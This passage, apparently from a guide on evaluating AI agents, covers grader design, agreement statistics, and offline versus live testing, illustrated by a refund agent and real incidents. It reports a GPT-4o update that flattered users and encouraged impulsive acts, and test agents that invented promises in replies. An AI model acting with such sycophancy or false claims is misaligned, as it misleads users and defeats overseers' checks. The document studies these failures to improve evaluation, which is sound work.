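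Repeated runs are still useful for comparing versions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined many pairs of models and found that when two models were compared question by question, variation between repeated answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either comparing them question by question or averaging over repeated answers lowered this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

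Cost limits how many times a team can run each task. *AgentAssay* puts a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so running 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time the team changed its agent. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) estimates that evaluating each harness in its experiment ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. The extra runs might not have helped much, because the main uncertainty may have come from differences among the 27 attempts at improvement. For the refund agent, a sensible compromise is to run most tasks a few times and reserve the larger number of runs for tasks where failure could cause serious harm and tasks whose results have changed.

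### Capability suites and regression suites

The right pass rate depends on what the suite is for. Anthropic's engineers distinguish capability suites, which contain tasks the agent still struggles with, from regression suites, which contain tasks it already handles. A capability suite should start with a low pass rate so the agent has room to improve. A regression suite should stay close to 100%, and a drop means something has broken.

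The high starting point makes regressions easier to detect. By the same calculation, a fall from 99% to 96% takes about 420 runs per version to detect, compared with 2,900 for a fall from 80% to 77%. But if the shop required every task to pass on the first try, it would block most good releases, or its staff would get used to ignoring failures. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on each of 100 tasks has only a 37% chance of passing them all in one go. Running each failed task several more times separates most chance failures from real regressions. If a task's success rate has dropped to 50%, the agent has only a 3% chance of passing all five of five reruns.

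Rehan recommends running each test 10 to 50 times for agents in real use, but the TDAD experiment didn't include these repeated runs. Its 97% regression score on old tests may therefore reflect some chance failures and some passes by agents that had become less reliable.

As the agent improves, tasks can "graduate" to the regression suite, which checks that the agent can still do them reliably. The shop's agent might judge damage from a blurred photograph correctly in 20% of trials at first, and in 49 out of 50 a year later, when the task could graduate. Three passes in a row would be too little evidence, since an agent that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of doing that. When the easiest tasks graduate, the average score on the suite they leave falls even though the agent is no worse, so the shop should compare versions only on tasks that both have run.

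A capability suite can no longer show improvement once an agent passes every task, and progress can be hard to see well before then. Anthropic's guide describes how Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo had tested the model on coding problems to be solved in one attempt, but the model's gains were on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests, which showed the improvement much more clearly.

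## Code, AI and human graders

A shop can run its refund agent thousands of times and still get the wrong pass rate if the grader accepts bad refunds. Every test needs a way to check whether the output is correct, which software testers call an oracle. In a 1981 passage quoted by DevelopSense, a site on software testing, William Howden defined the oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output, which could be a table, a value worked out by hand, a simulation or an informal description of the requirements.

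The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program's behaviour is correct for a given input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck in automated testing, because a person has to check the output when there is no automatic oracle. For `refund_due`, the oracle is the number 40 that the programmer typed into the test, but a single stored answer is not enough to test the refund agent.

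Some methods can check an agent's output without a full reference answer. In metamorphic testing, the tester compares the results of related inputs. For example, the agent should pay the same amount whether the customer writes "it leaks" or "water comes out of the bottom", and a test can check this without knowing the correct amount. The test will miss the error if both payments are wrong in the same way.

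### What each kind of grader can judge

A code grader compares the database, the tool calls or the text of a reply with fixed conditions. It is fast and cheap, and it gives the same result every time. It can check whether $40 went to the right card, but not whether the agent explained the refund clearly. It also rejects correct answers in a form its author didn't expect.

An AI grader is a language model that reads some or all of the transcript and grades it according to written instructions, a practice often called "LLM-as-a-judge". It can grade replies however they are worded and assess criteria such as clarity. It costs more than code, its verdicts can vary between runs, and somebody has to check them against human judgment.

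Anthropic's guide treats expert human review as the gold standard for quality, but such review is slow and expensive, and reviewers tire and disagree with one another. Like any other grader, they need to see the outcome as well as the conversation.

Anthropic's engineers advise grading with code where possible and with AI where the task needs flexibility, and using people mainly to check those graders. The developer then has to combine the verdicts, for example by requiring every grader to pass or by setting a threshold for the weighted total of their scores. With weighted scores alone, a warm reply could make up for a skipped identity check. The shop would do better to require the identity check and the correct payment, and give partial credit for the rest.

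### Grading the outcome or the path

An outcome grader checks the state of the world at the end of a trial, while a path grader checks how the agent got there. Anthropic's engineers usually prefer to grade what the agent produced. They found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, which developers are often tempted to write, are too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't anticipate.

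*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an example from a simulated refund desk. The written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, pay the refund or pass the case to staff, and then reply. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the agent to call the tools in this order. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, and it accepted all 100 correct runs by a scripted agent. But when a language model was the agent, the rule rejected 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other code checks. The model may have skipped a necessary step in some of those 27 runs, but the results on scripted runs did not indicate that the rule would reject more than half of the 47.

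Grading only the outcome has the opposite weakness. Like a real payment system, the payment tool in Mohammadi's simulation will refund an order even if the agent never checked eligibility. If the customer is eligible for a full refund, the database ends up correct and the run passes. The same agent might refund a customer who isn't eligible.

The shop should therefore test a step when the step is a requirement. It can require a successful identity check before any payment, and let the agent read the policy before or after that check. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) grades the steps taken by agents that operate a computer, without requiring one fixed sequence. Its grader identifies which subgoal each step serves, then judges whether that subgoal is feasible at that point and whether the step makes progress towards it.

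### Good answers that graders rejected

Anthropic's guide describes how Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The engineers consider its solution better for the user than the expected one. The airline might disagree, since it wrote the policy and would bear the cost of the loophole. If the airline would accept the booking, the test's expected answer is wrong; otherwise, the policy needs a clearer rule. Someone has to read the transcript to discover that either the test or the policy needs fixing.

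Opus 4.5 at first scored only 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced their results exactly. After the team fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Because the harness changed too, the rise can't all be due to grading, but anyone who had trusted the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

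The faulty METR tasks passed only agents that beat the stated score, so they penalized only the models that followed the instruction, including Claude. This could have put the wrong model first, whereas a grader that is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores but keeps the ranking.

In all three cases the grader was too strict, and the models it marked down included Anthropic's own. Developers have more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a good one, so wrong passes can go unnoticed for longer. A team that tunes its agent against a grader that is too lenient rewards whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

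### Building an AI grader

Anthropic recommends a clear, structured rubric and a separate AI grader for each quality. It also recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. The shop might use one grader for the clarity of the reply and another for its accuracy, with instructions like these:

```text
Compare each statement in the agent's reply with the tool results.

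The grader returns PASS if the results support every statement about the order, the payment and the policy. It returns FAIL if a statement conflicts with the results or reports an action that the agent did not take. If the results needed to check a statement are missing, it returns UNKNOWN.

Quote the statement that decided your verdict.
```

Next, the shop's staff grade a sample of transcripts without seeing the AI's verdicts. *MM-ToolSandbox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, used three experts and 100 transcripts. Each expert received exactly what the AI grader had, including its instructions, the completion criteria and the changes to the database, so any disagreement would reflect a difference in judgment rather than information. This method can't reveal evidence that both the experts and the AI lacked, so the shop might also have someone check a few cases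 against its full records.

The experts also judged whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly. This matters for the refund agent too, which may fail a test only because the simulated customer gave the wrong order number.

If the grader disagrees with the staff, the developer can reword the rubric and try again. The final comparison should use new transcripts, since a rubric can fit the examples used to revise it without working as well on others.

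### Measuring agreement and correcting for errors

Suppose the staff have graded 200 transcripts and found 100 good and 100 bad. The AI grader passes 90 of the good ones and fails 80 of the bad ones. Its sensitivity, the share of good runs that it passes, is 0.9. Its specificity, the share of bad runs that it fails, is 0.8. (Studies that count faults instead of successes use the two words the other way round.)

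The grader and the staff agree on 170 transcripts, or 85%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The staff pass 50% of the transcripts and the grader passes 55%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 50% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

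Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad runs. If 95% of the runs were good, the same grader would agree with the staff 89.5% of the time, but its kappa would fall to 0.39. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, attributes one of its kappas being low despite similar accuracy to this effect, and treats accuracy as easier to interpret. But if 95% of the runs were good, a grader that passed every run would be 95% accurate. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids both problems.

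They also allow the shop to correct its pass rate. The observed rate consists of good runs that the grader passes and bad runs that it passes by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader passes 74% of new runs, the estimated true pass rate is (0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.70, or about 77%. The grader wrongly failed nearly 8% of all runs and wrongly passed nearly 5%, which accounts for the three-point difference.

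This estimate is uncertain because the sample has only 100 good transcripts. The real sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.96, which would put the true pass rate anywhere from 84% down to 71%. The formula also corrects only the overall rate, so it can't identify which verdicts were wrong. It assumes that the grader makes errors as often on the new runs as it did on the sample. If a new version of the agent writes more confident replies and the grader wrongly passes more of them, the corrected rate will rise even if the agent hasn't improved.

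Grader errors also make changes harder to detect. With a perfect grader, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 runs per version. With this grader, the same fall would appear as 76% to 73.9%, and detecting it would take about 6,700 runs per version.

### How AI graders perform on agent transcripts

Several recent studies report close agreement between AI graders and people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that adapt to a user's preferences, two people each checked half of 100 transcripts. They agreed with the AI on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement on whole tasks can be lower, however. If a task had ten criteria and disagreements were independent, the person and the AI would agree on all ten only 64% of the time.

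*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) found kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a GPT-4.1 grader judging the subgoals of a GPT-5 agent. But the sample had only 73 subgoals, and the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the grader. An agent with an under-specified goal will produce many ambiguous cases, so this method hides the grader's most important errors for that kind of agent.

Human graders don't always agree on whether an agent succeeded either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students graded 931 transcripts of phone agents, with two to four students on each. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

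Other results show consistent biases in AI graders. *iOSWorld* compared two AI graders with people on 128 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. The more lenient grader gave an average score of 0.83, while people gave 0.70. It wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for the other grader. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that AI graders may prefer longer transcripts even when the extra steps add nothing, and may overlook tool calls that use wrong values or name tools that don't exist.

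Mohammadi measured such errors without relying on human verdicts. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, by changing one step in copies of the scripted agent's correct runs. Four of the faults, such as paying without checking eligibility, left the agent's reply unchanged. In the other two, the agent stopped early or added an invented promise to its reply. The table shows the percentage of runs each grader marked as faulty.

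| Grader | Correct runs | Faults that leave the reply unchanged | Stopping early | Invented promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code rules | 0 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, reading only the request and reply | 33 | 54.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 0 | 100 | 96 | 18 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 100 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |

The model that read only the request and reply flagged over half of the faulty runs in which the fault left the reply unchanged. It can't have detected those faults, because it read the same text as in the correct runs. It flagged some kinds of request even when the run was correct, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. To expose this, Mohammadi recommends grading each faulty run alongside the correct run it came from, and subtracting the share of correct runs flagged from the share of faulty runs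 flagged.

The smallest model flagged nearly everything, so its verdicts contain practically no information. A developer who tested it only on faulty runs would still think it almost perfect. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, so the correction formula would divide by almost zero.

The grader's instructions also affect which errors it catches. In a later test, Mohammadi showed the 14-billion-parameter model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. It still flagged every refund that the agent paid without an eligibility check or in the wrong amount. But it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

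The model checked every step of a run but often missed invented promises in the reply. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the tool results. The model found the steps correct and passed the run. It caught an invented voucher offer all eight times, but caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 runs. This supports using a separate grader for the accuracy of the reply, although Mohammadi didn't test one. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost with no measurable gain, because the model usually made the same mistake all three times.

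Both models were small and far behind the current best, so these percentages don't indicate how well a leading model would do. But no model can find a fault that leaves no trace in the text it receives. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a language model ran the refund desk, the code rules and a check of the outcome identified 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early. The step-checking grader flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. Updating the program that runs the model can also change a grader's results. With a newer version, the reply-only grader flagged 23 of the 100 correct runs instead of 33, so the shop should recalibrate after any such change.

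### When competent people disagree

Two staff members may disagree about a reply because one missed something, or because the criterion allows more than one reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study the second case. A rating is indeterminate when a single person could reasonably give more than one answer. For example, a staff member might think both yes and no are defensible answers to whether the agent was "helpful" when it offered a voucher before a refund. Most studies make people choose one answer, so they don't record that those people would have accepted the other.

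A developer can pick the wrong AI grader when staff have to choose one verdict for replies that could reasonably pass or fail. Suppose staff grade 100 replies, consider both verdicts reasonable for 30 of them, and pass all 30 when they have to choose. Grader A agrees with them on the 70 clear replies but fails the 30 unclear ones. Grader B passes the unclear ones but gets 10 of the clear ones wrong. B agrees with the staff 90% of the time and A only 70%, even though the staff would consider all of A's verdicts reasonable.

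Guerdan and colleagues found similar reversals in experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight language models. On one task, judging whether comments were toxic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by the usual method and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers allowed for more than one reasonable answer, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral's did. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often people would have accepted a second answer. At the low end of that range, the best of the forced-choice measures did nearly as well as the new method, so the size of the problem depends on how often a task really has more than one reasonable answer.

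Their first recommendation is to add a "Maybe" option and tell graders to use it when both verdicts are reasonable. This differs from "Unknown", which means the grader lacks information. If the shop can't add the option, it can ask graders to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. If it already has a large set of forced choices, it can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample, about 100 in the experiments, and use them to estimate how graders would have answered the rest without being forced to choose.

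The person who uses the results can then decide how to treat unclear cases. The shop might count "Maybe" as a failure on protecting private data but as a pass on friendliness. If staff keep answering "Maybe" about vouchers, the owner probably hasn't settled the policy. People's criteria can also drift as they grade, so two people may disagree partly because they have read different transcripts.

### Expert disagreement about research proposals

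In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested AI graders on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers graded each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

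Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence but 49% across all confidence levels, so discussion alone didn't produce the improvement.

Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct these mistakes. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views on how much importance, practicality and novelty should count. More careful reading wouldn't necessarily resolve those disagreements.

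For the final test, they kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would match these preferences 77% of the time, based on comparing the first researcher's scores with scores drawn from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals. A more usual comparison, which uses one other person's scores for both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

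The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and the other models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of agents but scored near chance here, so a model that works well as an agent may not grade such work well.

Part of the problem was that when both proposals came from the same question, models often focused on how well each one answered it, despite rubric instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated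 probabilities by up to 25 points.

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so matching the researchers' judgments doesn't show that a judgment is right. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected in a comment that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals, or ten minutes each.

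A shop can apply the same comparison to its own graders by first measuring how often two members of staff agree. An AI grader that matches one of them 75% of the time is about as good as a colleague if the two agree 77% of the time, but poor if they agree 98% of the time.

### When a person should decide

A person should review any run where the AI grader answers "Unknown" or "Maybe", or where two graders disagree. If the AI grader passes a reply that confirms a refund but the database shows no payment, either the agent made a false claim or one of the graders is faulty. People should also read failed runs before the team acts on the score, because the grader may have rejected a valid solution. Anthropic's engineers don't take scores at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts.

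The number of false alarms determines whether this is practical. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. At the rates in Mohammadi's test, the reply-only grader would flag about 344 runs, of which only 31 would be faulty. The step-checking grader would flag about 43 of the faulty runs. It raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, which would add 34 runs and bring the total to 77. Staff could read 77 transcripts, but they might stop reading carefully if nine out of ten alarms were false, as they would be with the reply-only grader.

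Someone also needs to read runs that passed. In this example, the step-checking grader would miss about seven faulty runs, and a random sample of 100 passes would probably include at most one of them. A targeted search works better when the shop knows the grader's weakness, so staff could read the passed runs in which the agent promised something. For rare and serious harms, such as revealing a customer's address, they should review every suspected case, regardless of how the AI graded it.

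When two people disagree about a run, they can follow the procedure from *TASTE*, grading it separately and then comparing their reasons. If one overlooked the delivery date, they can correct the verdict. If they disagree about whether a loyal customer deserves an exception, the shop's owner has to decide, and the developer can add the decision to the rubric.

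## Evaluation before release and evaluation in use

Even with good graders, the shop's suite contains only complaints that somebody has prepared. Offline evaluation tests an agent on prepared tasks without real users, while online evaluation measures it in use, with real customers and payments. Offline tests harm nobody, and the shop can repeat them freely. But the shop can learn only from real use whether the tasks resemble what customers ask for and whether customers are better off.

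### Borderline cases

The two kinds of evaluation can use the same messages and graders. They differ in whether the agent's actions reach a real user.

Suppose the shop feeds last month's messages to a new version of the agent. The messages are real, but no customer sees the replies, so this replay is offline. The replay stops being realistic once the new version departs from the old one. If the new version asks for a photograph where the old one asked for an order number, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits. The shop can stop at that point and grade only the next step, or let a simulated customer take over. Replay works better for agents that get most of their instructions at the start. *Evals for Taste*, a session at an Anthropic conference in May 2026, described a replayable suite for a slide-making agent, built from real user projects. For each change of model, the suite measured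 quality, cost and speed in under six hours.

An AI grader that reads live conversations is part of online evaluation, even if the shop also uses it offline. The conversations are real, but each score is still an AI judgment, and there is usually no reference solution to compare it with.

Staff who use the agent for their own work are real users, but unusual ones, because they know how the product is meant to behave and may use a different version from the one released to the public.

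### Watching an agent at work

Online evaluation starts with logging each message, tool call and result, along with the versions of the model, instructions and harness that produced them. Without the versions, the shop can't trace a rise in complaints to a particular change. The log can show that the agent paid $40 on day thirty-one, but not whether it should have done so.

To find that out, the shop grades a random sample of conversations, along with any others that look suspicious. Grading with large models is expensive at this scale. *Thoughts on Evals*, by Raindrop, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, describes training small models instead. Each one scans millions of events for one problem, such as an agent stuck in a loop or replying in the wrong language.

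Customers also signal problems deliberately, with a thumbs-down or a complaint, and through their behaviour, such as asking to speak to a person or writing again about the same order. These signals can reveal unexpected problems, but according to Anthropic's guide to agent evals, feedback is sparse, comes from a self-selected group and rarely explains what went wrong.

In a staged release, the shop gives a new version to perhaps 1% of customers, watches these signals, and then moves to 10% and finally everyone. This limits how many people a bad version affects, but it doesn't by itself show that the version caused a change in the signals. If the new agent handles Monday's customers and the old one Tuesday's, the signals may differ because people return more things after a weekend.

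A randomised comparison, or A/B test, solves that problem:

1. The shop chooses a measure in advance, such as the share of customers who write again about the same refund within seven days.
2. It also chooses measures that mustn't get worse, such as the total paid out in error. These are called guardrail metrics.
3. It assigns each customer at random to the old or new version and keeps her there, so that she doesn't meet two different agents in one dispute.
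4. After a planned period, it compares the groups. A difference too large to be chance is due to the version.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped improvement. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a metric they weren't trying to improve, such as crash rate or session length, got worse. These figures cover experiments at Spotify in general, so they don't give a failure rate for agents.

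| Method | What it can establish | Typical wait | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | What the agent did | None | Some loss of privacy |
| Sampled grading | How common a recognised fault is | Hours to days | Faults reach them before anyone grades the conversation |
| User signals | That something is wrong, including faults nobody expected | Hours to weeks | They have to find the fault |
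| Staged release | Whether a new version causes obvious trouble | Hours to days | A small group takes the risk |
| A/B test | Whether the version changed a chosen measure | Hours to weeks | One group has the worse version until the test ends |

Estimates of how long A/B tests take range from hours (Raindrop) to days or weeks (Anthropic's guide). A busy site can count angry messages within hours, but however much traffic it has, it must wait seven days to measure how many customers write again within that time.

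### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product built around the models. The API, which gives other developers direct access to the models, was unaffected.

In the first change, on March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium, and on April 7 the company restored the higher default.

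In this case, the offline tests had measured the loss correctly, but they couldn't show whether users would accept it in exchange for speed, because that depended on what users wanted. Usage figures would have been misleading too, since most users kept the default even though many disliked it enough to complain.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude carried on with its tasks, but as the session went on it lost track of the reasons for its earlier decisions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes had the same cause.

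The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and staff had used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

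On April 16, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new instruction that limited the agent's text between tool calls to 25 words and its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

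Users had the lower effort setting for 34 days, the memory bug for 15 and the word limits for four. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. The changes also affected different users at different times, which made the decline look general and inconsistent.

The case supports using evidence from live use, because users' reports prompted the search and, by Anthropic's account, made the fixes possible. But offline tests could have caught two of the three problems. A test that resumed an idle session and continued for several turns might have exposed the memory bug, and the suite that found the 3% drop could have been run before the release. Complaints alone would have been a poor way to find that drop, since detecting a three-point difference can take thousands of runs even under controlled conditions.

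Anthropic's remedies cover both kinds of evaluation. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Engineers will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and will keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might trade intelligence for something else will also go through an observation period and a gradual release. The company is also improving its automatic code reviewer. When engineers gave the reviewer the relevant code repositories and reran it on the faulty change, it found the memory bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

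Anthropic had a similar problem seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, describes bugs in the servers that ran its models. One bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English messages.

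Anthropic's usual checks, including releases to small "canary" groups, missed these faults. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. An agent can write a line of broken code, then notice and fix it, so a grader that checks only the final result will pass the run. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly if users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

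After those bugs, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Running prepared tasks on live servers is still offline evaluation, since no user is involved, but it can reveal server faults that a separate test system would miss. It probably wouldn't have exposed the 2026 problems unless the tasks also ran through the public version of Claude Code, with its instructions and its handling of idle sessions.

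### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that both offline and online evaluations were favourable before the release.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't report sycophancy as such. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had research under way on related problems, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the model on the basis of the offline and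 A/B test results, despite the testers' impressions.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. People can enjoy agreement that is bad for them, so a more flattering model can score higher on such measures. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training, which it believes helped weaken the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Because these ratings had helped train the model, they weren't an independent check on it.

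Live use exposed the problem within days, but millions of people had the update by then. OpenAI has since promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and add an optional early-access stage for users willing to give detailed feedback.

Anthropic's guide compares combining evaluation methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which one layer covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places. OpenAI had offline tests, A/B tests and expert review, but neither the offline tests nor the A/B tests measured sycophancy. The expert reviewers noticed a hint of it, but OpenAI overruled them.

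### The dispute over tests and live evidence

Companies that sell tools for one kind of evaluation have argued publicly that it matters more than the other. Li and Goyal (2025) argued for tests before release in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*, published that September on the blog of Braintrust, which sells evaluation software. Goyal is Braintrust's chief executive.

Li and Goyal argue that A/B testing suits products whose variants are expensive to build. A bank might design two ways of opening an account and wait weeks to see which works better. An AI system can produce twenty variants of its own instructions in an afternoon, too many for the bank to try on customers one after another, but offline evals can compare them all at once. Li and Goyal therefore advise using evals instead of A/B tests wherever possible. They keep A/B tests for parts of a product without AI, and for questions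 such as how a slower model affects real users.

The argument about speed is sound, especially for a small company that would need months of traffic to compare twenty versions. But the evals have to reward the right thing. In Li and Goyal's example, a team fixes the formatting of replies so that users are more likely to accept them. An eval can confirm that the formatting changed, but the team needs data from users to find out whether they accept more replies.

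Raindrop replied that live use increasingly shows how an agent really behaves, though it admits it has an incentive to think so. It argues that teams usually add a test after they find a failure, so a test suite comes to cover problems they already know about. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* makes a similar point, that nobody can write test cases for inputs they can't predict. Raindrop recommends about 100 cases to catch known and disastrous faults, followed by a release to a small share of users. When a new model comes out, a team could send it 1% of traffic and see whether users become more frustrated.

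Raindrop also compares evals to testing when companies sold software on CD-ROMs. A bug could then remain in use for years, whereas a web company can fix one in minutes. This is a good reason to test less when a mistake is easy to undo, but not when an agent might send money to a stranger. Monitoring also depends partly on knowing which faults to look for. Raindrop can train a model to detect "replies in the wrong language" only after someone has thought of that fault, although complaints and unusual patterns can still lead staff to new ones.

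To support its case, Raindrop quotes *Building AI Products In The Probabilistic Era* (Segato, 2025), an essay by an engineer who had worked on Replit's agent, which builds apps from plain-language descriptions. Segato writes that A/B tests in production are critical and that an evaluation suite will always lag behind what users do. Replit's users, for example, started making games, which the company hadn't planned for.

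Raindrop leaves out the next part of the essay, which is less favourable to Raindrop's argument. Segato thinks testing in production may be even harder than offline testing, because an A/B test requires a measure of success. If users send the agent more messages, they may be building something ambitious or be stuck on a bug, and if they send fewer, the agent may have become more efficient or they may have given up. Customer retention after several months would be a better measure, but Replit couldn't wait that long to release each feature. Segato suggests sorting requests by type and comparing results within each type, for instance by measuring how often users who want a certain kind of web app write something positive after three exchanges. Segato also wants every feature tested both offline and in production.

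An under-specified goal therefore complicates both offline and online evaluation. In offline evaluation, somebody has to decide what counts as a good result before writing the grader. In online evaluation, a team makes that decision when it chooses a measure, and can do so without noticing. The shop that picks "fewer customers write again" has decided to count a case as a success whenever the customer doesn't write back.

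Spotify proposes running evals first and A/B tests second. Evals verify that a change does what its developers intended, which removes weak candidates before they take up users' time. An A/B test then checks whether the change helps users and whether it damages anything else. This seems right for a company with Spotify's traffic. Spotify is less convincing when it suggests that a controlled experiment would have revealed the gains from Claude Opus 4.5 that Qodo's coding tests missed, because Qodo saw those gains more clearly by building better offline tests.

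The companies' practices are more alike than their posts suggest. Raindrop relies on evals when it changes its own product, and says it couldn't avoid breaking things without them. *How we made continuous trace intelligence possible at scale* (Goyal, 2026) describes a tool for finding patterns in live transcripts, which Braintrust was selling by June 2026.

### ViBench and what it predicts

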